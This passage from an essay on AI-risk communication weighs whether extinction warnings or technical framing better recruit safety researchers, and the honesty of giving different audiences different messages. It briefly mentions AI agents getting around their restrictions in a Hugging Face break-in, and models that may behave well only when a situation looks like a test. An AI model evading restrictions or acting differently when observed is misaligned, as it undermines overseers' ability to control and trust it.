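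These accounts may still exaggerate how well warnings recruit. The grantmaker picked people whose work she admired, and an AI model wrote the summaries. Coefficient Giving ran the survey partly to assess its own grants, and 60% of respondents named something it funded. Eli Rose, who worked on the previous survey in 2020, said it had concentrated on people likely to have been influenced recently. Respondents also included policy staff and organisers who may never have trained a model. None of these sources includes people who dismissed a warning as silly and never thought about alignment again.

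The field also selects people for their views. MATS asked applicants for summer 2026 to rank AI risks and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ranking. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. High scorers may have been shortlisted because they knew more about the subject or were better researchers. But if programmes prefer people who already share their concerns about AI, most of their graduates will remember having worried, whatever first drew people to apply.

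### Applications, books and videos

MATS has published no official data series on this question for 2025 and 2026. The most detailed figures are in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), an unsigned analysis hosted outside the programme's website.

| Cohort | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2025 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 |
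| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Applications for the summer programme rose by 23% in 2025 and by 52% in 2026. This growth is fast but far below the 20-fold rise over three years that Transformer reported, so either most of that rise must have come earlier or Transformer must have counted applications differently. The programme made about 120 offers for summer 2026, roughly one for every 18 applicants, which is consistent with MATS's estimate that it selects between 4% and 7%.

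It is unclear how many of these applicants were already practitioners. The analysis includes a table in which the share with doctorates falls from 28% to 8% in the latest cohort, but the accompanying text describes a modest decline. The education figures for that cohort add up to only 75%, so missing answers could explain much of the drop. MATS also takes undergraduates and policy specialists, and neither group belongs in a test of premise 4.

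The summer 2026 applicants had plenty of time to come across *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Either could have contributed to the faster growth, as could the progress of AI over the same year or changes to the programme, which reviewed applications centrally for the first time. The published figures don't record why people applied.

Popular videos leave the same gap. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that 80,000 Hours expected its film about *AI 2027* to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and that it had 8.9 million by December 2025. Viewers spent about 1.4 million hours watching it, which cost 80,000 Hours roughly 11 cents an hour. But the team lacked good data on who was watching or whether they did anything afterwards. Messinger thought an hour of viewing might be worth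 between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. The team wanted viewers to act, but had not decided what to ask of them.

There is one hint that videos reach future researchers. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone who worked on a survey by the nonprofit AI Safety Support estimated, based on when the answers arrived, that half its respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who explains alignment on YouTube. This suggests that people who want to join the field watch Miles, though they may have wanted to join before they found his channel. Miles also mostly explains technical ideas, so if his videos did draw people in, that would be evidence for popular teaching at least as much as for frightening stories.

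Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people *AI 2027*, the book or the videos led into research. The simplest way to find out would be to ask on application forms what first interested people and what made them apply now. A training programme could go further by randomly assigning machine-learning researchers to receive an invitation that describes either a research problem or the danger of takeover. If 1% of people normally applied, detecting a doubling to 2% would take about 2,300 people per invitation, which is feasible for a programme that already attracts that many applicants. The organisers would need to check a year later which recruits were still doing safety research.

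### Incentives and motives

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, offered a way to make sense of the conflict between these accounts. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) distinguishes extrinsic measures, which use rules or rewards to get researchers to pursue beneficial AI whether or not they want to, from intrinsic measures, which encourage them to want to. Baum thought that earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures, although researchers' own motives mattered at least as much and could determine whether those measures worked.

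If a conference requires every paper to discuss how its methods might cause harm, the rule will improve the research only when the researcher cares about the answer. A researcher who thinks it is a bureaucratic nuisance will write two empty sentences, while one who cares may notice a problem and change the experiment.

Technical framing appeals largely to extrinsic motives. It presents safety work as something researchers can do and still publish, which removes a career penalty. In Hobbhahn's conversations, people often cared most about finding a way to combine safety with an academic career. Technical framing can also appeal to curiosity, an intrinsic motive, but being curious about a puzzle is different from wanting AI to be safe. Krueger was surprised by how few AI researchers took up alignment out of intellectual curiosity, even though it raised the kind of foundational problems that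 scientists usually enjoy.

A warning of catastrophe can motivate people in a way that technical framing doesn't. It gives them a reason to accept lower pay or to keep going when reviewers reject a paper, but not a next step. That would explain why people who have spent years in the field so often remember a frightening book, while busy academics with established careers respond better to a research question. Most of the people in the eight stories met the warnings at school or university, before they had a research topic to give up. Hobbhahn also found students more receptive than professors, though he spoke to only a few professors.

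The explanation is plausible but untested, and it complicates premise 4. If motive and method are both necessary, removing mention of catastrophe from every message to researchers might lead more of them to listen but fewer to stay.

### Safety in name only

Critics of technical framing worry that the researchers it recruits may not change what they work on. For example, a student who makes image classifiers cope with blurry photographs might hear a technical pitch, add a sentence about AI safety to his paper's introduction, and submit the paper to a safety workshop without changing his experiments. The field would appear to have gained a researcher, but his work would not have made anyone safer from an AI takeover.

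According to Hobbhahn, many academics who asked how they could contribute to AI safety were more interested in making their existing topic sound like safety than in changing it substantially. He admits to having done the same and thinks it is an understandable response to the risks of an academic career. Relabeling work this way would also inflate counts of safety papers, such as the count by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh.

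Some recruits might even increase the danger. Krueger argues that treating safety as a branch of machine learning makes it hard to distinguish safety research from research on making AI more capable. The methods that taught language models to follow instructions made them much more useful but, in Krueger's view, did little to make them trustworthy. Krueger calls the result a "ditch of danger", in which alignment works well enough for companies to sell AI widely but not well enough to prevent a disaster. Recruits have no reason to distinguish between these two levels of alignment if the framing they are given never mentions disaster.

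Defenders of technical framing can reply that a researcher's motives don't determine the value of the result. A method for detecting deception works equally well if its inventor only wanted a publication. Hobbhahn found that academics had already produced a rich literature on robustness and interpretability, some of it exactly what he needed, and that safety researchers were sometimes reinventing it. People who have merely relabelled their work as safety research also review papers, teach students and advise funders, so their goodwill has some value.

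Recruits may also change their minds once they are working in the field. In 2021 and 2022, Krueger noticed established AI professors becoming seriously worried about extinction as they watched language models improve. Training programmes can also screen for commitment. MATS says its only goal is to reduce catastrophic risks, and asks for people who want more than "a general career in AI".

This reply works best when the research problems are well chosen. Companies will pay for a model that follows instructions whether or not they worry about takeover, so another researcher working on that may add little safety. They have less commercial reason to find out whether a model behaves well only because the situation looks like a test, so an extra researcher there is probably worth more. However, good problems go out of date as AI changes. A researcher who came for the publications may stay with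 a stale problem as long as conferences accept the papers, while someone who is worried about the outcome has a reason to move on. Screening also weakens the case for technical framing, because a programme that selects people who already worry about catastrophe depends on something else having worried them.

### Pay, jobs and better AI

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. It attributes some of the growth to public interest in AI but much of it to deliberate recruiting and training. 80,000 Hours has a stake in that explanation because it does such recruiting itself, although the 2023 survey supports the explanation.

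Funding made the recruiting possible. The Coefficient Giving team that funds training and outreach gave away more than $150 million in 2025. MATS offers fellows a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing and food. A student whose alternative is an unpaid summer might apply even if the invitation were badly written. MATS (2026) reports that, of 123 former fellows surveyed, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs and 24 with providing professional connections. Fellows who felt they had benefited were probably more likely to reply.

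MATS also reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. The training may explain only part of this figure, because the programme picks able, committed people, many of whom might have found jobs in the field anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of the training's effect.

Progress in AI probably explains more of the field's growth than any change in message. Researchers took up alignment in large numbers when language models made it useful. Hobbhahn found that his conversations got easier partly because people could by then picture the danger. Better AI also brings in money and creates jobs, so even complete salary records would not separate the effect of technical progress from the effect of funding. There is no comparable evidence that the field grew faster when speakers became more technical or slower when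 they became more dramatic.

People who already want to work in AI safety also find it hard to get in. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. MATS has about 18 applicants for every offer, so a shortage of mentors and jobs may now limit the field more than a shortage of interest. If so, a more attractive message would add few researchers unless it reached better candidates than those already applying, and most of the people it attracted would be rejected.

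## Giving different messages to different audiences

Premise 5 is that speakers can keep the public message and the technical message apart. In 2026 they mostly could not, because researchers inside the companies publicly issued the starkest warnings themselves. Keeping the messages apart would also raise a question of honesty, since anyone who later compared them might feel deceived.

### The audiences overlap

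Researchers had discussed their p(doom) figures for years, mostly with each other. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic when millions of people learned of these figures, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger backed him. Hubinger gave everyone the same number, but researchers and the public understood it differently. Inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders compare it with risks they know. Axios, for example, asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

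Speakers can't choose which of their warnings will spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's posts, which drew more than 100 million views, with statements from two similar resignations. Jan Leike's complaint on leaving OpenAI in 2024, that safety had come second to products, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

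Lichtenberg suspects that the audience had changed more than the argument, because many Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. He also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach is no evidence that he is right. But his reach shows that a researcher who writes a frank post for colleagues can't know whether a thousand or a hundred million people will read it.

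Public warnings also reach practitioners, sometimes with unintended results. According to Arc, Shane Legg first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, one of the companies whose work Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop. Salon (2024) argues that people who warn of doom have done more to speed up AGI than people who openly want to speed it up. This is hard to establish because nobody knows what Legg and others would have done without the warnings.

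Old records also make it risky to tell two audiences different things. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites as evidence a 62-page record of a 2013 strategy debate between Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. In it, Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence years before he had a company. The record helps him now because he has said similar things since, but it would have embarrassed him if he had spent those years telling the public that the danger was imaginary.

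### When a partial message misleads

Nobody can say everything they believe in a twenty-minute talk. Suppose a researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone is giving a conference talk on robustness. Her talk is about a system for reading medical scans that fails when a hospital replaces its scanner.

A researcher might choose what to stress. She could spend her talk on scanners, because she studied them, and mention in one sentence that she also fears much worse failures from more powerful AI systems. This would not give her audience a false belief about the scans or about her.

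She might instead leave out her main belief, saying that the failures matter because patients could die and never mentioning a larger catastrophe. Everything she says is true, and she does care about the patients. But most listeners will assume that patients are her main reason for doing the work, which she knows is false.

Or she might say something she doesn't believe. When someone in the audience asks about extinction, she laughs and calls it science fiction so that people will keep taking her seriously. That is a lie, and the accuracy of her results doesn't excuse it.

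The omission is the hard case, and how bad it is depends on what the listener would use the missing information for. A reviewer checking the scan results doesn't need to know why she ran the experiment. A student deciding whether to spend five years in her group does need to know, because she may steer the work towards dangers he thinks are nonsense. A legislator asking her what the government should fund needs to know even more, because she may privately think that robustness research alone would do little to prevent the disaster she expects.

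Someone who gives different messages to different audiences can reduce the risk of misleading them by saying openly that she is leaving something out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did roughly this with extreme scenarios, so readers could tell that such scenarios had been raised and that the paper was not about them. Technical framing therefore doesn't require deceit, though it makes it easy to mislead by omission.

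### Leading listeners step by step

Safety advocates argued about this in online comments on Gates and Burns's study of which texts researchers liked. One commenter suggested introducing AI risk as uncontroversially as possible. A text that fitted a researcher's existing views might start them thinking about related questions and make them more receptive to arguments about extinction a few months or a year later.

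Another commenter found this frightening. A technique for easing people towards a conclusion works equally well if the conclusion is false, so advocates can't tell from its success whether they are right. If the case for AI risk didn't depend on whether people's arguments for it were true, the commenter wanted to throw those arguments out.

The first commenter replied that the proposal didn't involve saying anything untrue, and that sceptics would be welcome to use the same approach. Suggesting a topic also leaves listeners free to think it through and disagree, whereas pushing them to accept the idea of extinction all at once does not. A third commenter went further, arguing that if disaster might come soon, a rule of truthfulness was too constraining and advocates should use whatever arguments convinced people. The objector answered that people persuaded this way would be unlikely to do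 useful alignment research, and that a movement that recruited them would end up full of people who reason badly.

The objection to choosing arguments purely by their effect is sound. A campaigner who relied only on the AI Impacts poll results would have chosen the control text about music over two of the real arguments. The prediction about recruits is plausible but has less support, since nobody seems to have compared the later work of researchers who entered the field because of different arguments. People can also enter the field because of a poor argument and find a better one later.

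Teaching in steps, as mathematics teachers do, is not dishonest in itself. The test is whether each step would still convince a listener who knew where it led. A speaker can say at the start that the argument has an alarming conclusion, then begin with an ordinary example. This may lose a few listeners, but it gives the rest a fair chance to object.

### The case for saying it plainly

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect extinction should say so to everyone. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopted this as its communications strategy in 2024 and described it as "telling the truth as we know it". MIRI wrote that many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with it in private but softened the message in public. According to *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, MIRI's rules include sounding exactly as alarmed as the situation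 warrants and saying nothing that staff don't believe.

The fullest defence comes from Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*. He gives four reasons against hiding the worry behind job losses, bioterrorism or deepfakes:

1. It is dishonest, and listeners notice when an argument doesn't quite make sense.
2. It is probably unnecessary, because officials respond better to frank conversation.
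3. The remedies for deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop anyone building a superintelligence.
4. There may not be enough time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to extinction.

The first reason is most convincing when the proposed remedy doesn't fit the stated problem. A campaigner who wants to halt frontier AI worldwide but talks only about fake videos will sound odd, because a halt is a drastic response to that problem. The same message wouldn't sound odd from a campaigner who wants safety tests before release, since tests could catch several kinds of harm.

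The evidence for the second reason is mostly anecdotal. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares recalls a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, starting in as little as three years.

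Soares also counts endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one said they had no time. He acknowledges that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. These responses show that some serious people will accept a blunt warning, but not that a milder one would have done worse.

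Soares's dispute with a friend over SB 1047, a California bill, shows how hard the question is to settle. The bill would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write it, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He accepts that the veto fits both explanations.

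MIRI's plan for speaking plainly varied the level of detail by audience but kept the conclusion the same. It included introductory material for legislators and the public, and a detailed online reference for complications that would not fit in a popular book. MIRI also wanted to keep talking to very technical people, because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

Soares uses "courage" to refer to the content of a message rather than its tone, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* liked his examples of plain statements because they don't pressure the listener to agree.

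Under the rule, what people should say depends on what they believe. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone has one overriding message. But a researcher who puts the risk at 5% and also worries about job losses would mislead people by sounding like Yudkowsky.

### Beginning with concrete harms

A researcher who cares about both present harms and extinction risk can honestly begin with job losses, since the order is a matter of emphasis. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation wrote the extinction statement, said in 2023 that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to prioritise only them, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

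Campaigners have practical reasons to put the concrete harms first. Messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction in the Seismic Foundation's test, and in the Engagious focus groups, an account of a real break-in worked better than the opinions of company heads. Incident reports and outside audits can also help with several kinds of harm, so a listener who finds extinction absurd can still support these measures, but may reject them all if a campaigner asks for agreement about extinction first.

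This approach has the weakness Soares points to. Supporters who joined to protect children from chatbots may leave once a law does that, and they may feel used if they learn that the organisers had a larger worry all along. Organisers could avoid the second problem by mentioning that worry early, even in a single sentence. Researchers could test whether the sentence reduces signatures by adding it to half the copies of a petition for safety tests. They could then tell people who signed the other copies about the larger worry and ask whether they still trusted the organisers.

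### Whether warnings advertise the product

When company insiders warn the public, customers and investors also hear the warning. Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning could be true, sincere and good advertising at the same time. An AI said to be capable of wiping out civilisation also sounds capable of office tasks such as answering emails. Serazio pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping for enormous stock market listings, and thought the warnings helped to sell AI "intentional or not".

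In Jacobin, Richard Seymour calls this "criti-hype", a term from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour likewise accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI agents impress investors and get press coverage. The news site Zeteo published that essay paired with one by Soares.

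In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball makes a different complaint, which doesn't depend on whether the warnings help sell anything. He argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story, and that journalists assume the people who make AI must know best whether it will kill everyone. In his view, companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men building machines that nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. Bender had already called such warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

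Ball is right that training a language model doesn't qualify anyone to predict how governments or armies would respond to a dangerous one. But his claim that the industry imposed the story is harder to defend, since philosophers and nonprofits were telling it before most of these companies existed.

The marketing charge could be about motive or effect, and each would need different evidence. Critics could show motive with internal messages in which staff chose a warning because it would raise sales or the share price. They could also show that companies warn more before they raise money and go quiet when warnings start to cost them money. Axios noted that Hubinger's post came weeks before an expected listing, but the timing of one post is weak evidence of motive.

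A researcher could test for an effect by giving investors or corporate buyers descriptions of the same product, adding an extinction warning to half of the descriptions, and comparing what people would pay. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Alexander's replies mainly address motive. He cites the 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions too, and people rarely sacrifice that much money to promote a former employer.

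People who say they aren't worried about AI can also profit from that position. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* argues that there are incentives for doomsaying too. These incentives are a reason to check both sides' arguments, but they can't show which side is correct.

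None of this answers Serazio, because his claim doesn't require anyone to be insincere. The better replies to him question whether frightening messages help sell a product. Smith (2026) argues in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* that a product that will make customers useless and possibly kill them "is not a value proposition". Airlines reached a similar conclusion. Gioino (2026) describes in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* how, by the 1930s, their unwritten rules kept mountains, night flying and maintenance out of advertisements because each might make people think of a crash.

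Serazio's own research also fits poorly with his argument. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The ones he describes offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters. If the threat of extinction sold AI to consumers, companies would presumably use it in paid advertisements.

Investors and business customers may react differently from consumers. Gioino reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured business customers that its models are less risky than competitors' models. So the charge looks weak for consumers but remains unsettled for business customers and investors, although AI stocks fell around the time of the September warnings.

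### What a warning costs the messenger

In the September POLITICO poll, more Americans thought company heads' warnings were sincere than thought they were marketing. Trust in businesses' use of AI had already fallen by then, after two years of gains, according to a Gallup survey that Gioino cites. Gioino blames some of the distrust on the constant talk of safety. Amodei denies that warnings caused it and says the industry has yet to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. No experiment supports either explanation.

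Critics also attacked Coxon personally. Marcus reports that people spread false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but he defended Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. This is a sensible way to treat any insider, since someone who has worked in the industry for three years is a good source on what their colleagues believe but a much weaker one on what will happen to humanity.

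Opponents often use the label "doomer" to dismiss a speaker without discussing the argument. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* introduces Yudkowsky as a prominent doomer, a "combative autodidact" and a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. The label also groups together people who disagree. Hubinger puts the risk within ten years at more than 10%, while Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Readers who hear both called doomers may attribute to Hubinger a certainty he hasn't expressed. No one has tested whether the word lowers trust.

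Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that AI doomers "ought to stop working on" the technology, as Fortune reported. Whatever Huang's motives, people who warn about AI while building it have a credibility problem. Stanciuc reported Coxon's explanation that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. That reason is coherent, but a suspicious listener has to take it on trust. Coxon's resignation gave listeners some evidence of his sincerity beyond his word.

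Predicting when dangers will arrive creates a different risk. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complains that the industry has been announcing imminent dangers for years and that none has arrived. He compares these warnings to Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be gone in two years, and says the public is growing suspicious. The Hugging Face break-in partly counters his complaint, since AI agents did get around their restrictions, but it was far from apocalyptic.

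When a predicted date passes without extinction, how much confidence a listener should lose in the forecaster depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose the listener thinks it equally likely that the forecaster is right or that there is no danger. If the forecaster gave a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and ten years pass safely, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall only from 50% to 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95), because the forecaster also expected humanity to survive. If the forecaster had said 90%, it should fall to 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55).

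Coxon wrote that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Many readers will remember the date better than the word "could", so on 1 January 2031 they may judge the warning false, even if the risk was real.

So far, though, earlier warnings don't seem to have used up the public's attention. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), more than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, and then the subject faded. Six months after that article appeared, Coxon's warning reached a far larger audience than earlier ones had. But the 2023 letter set no date for a catastrophe, so it provides little evidence of what happens when such a date passes. *AI 2027* will be a better test because it has the year in its title.
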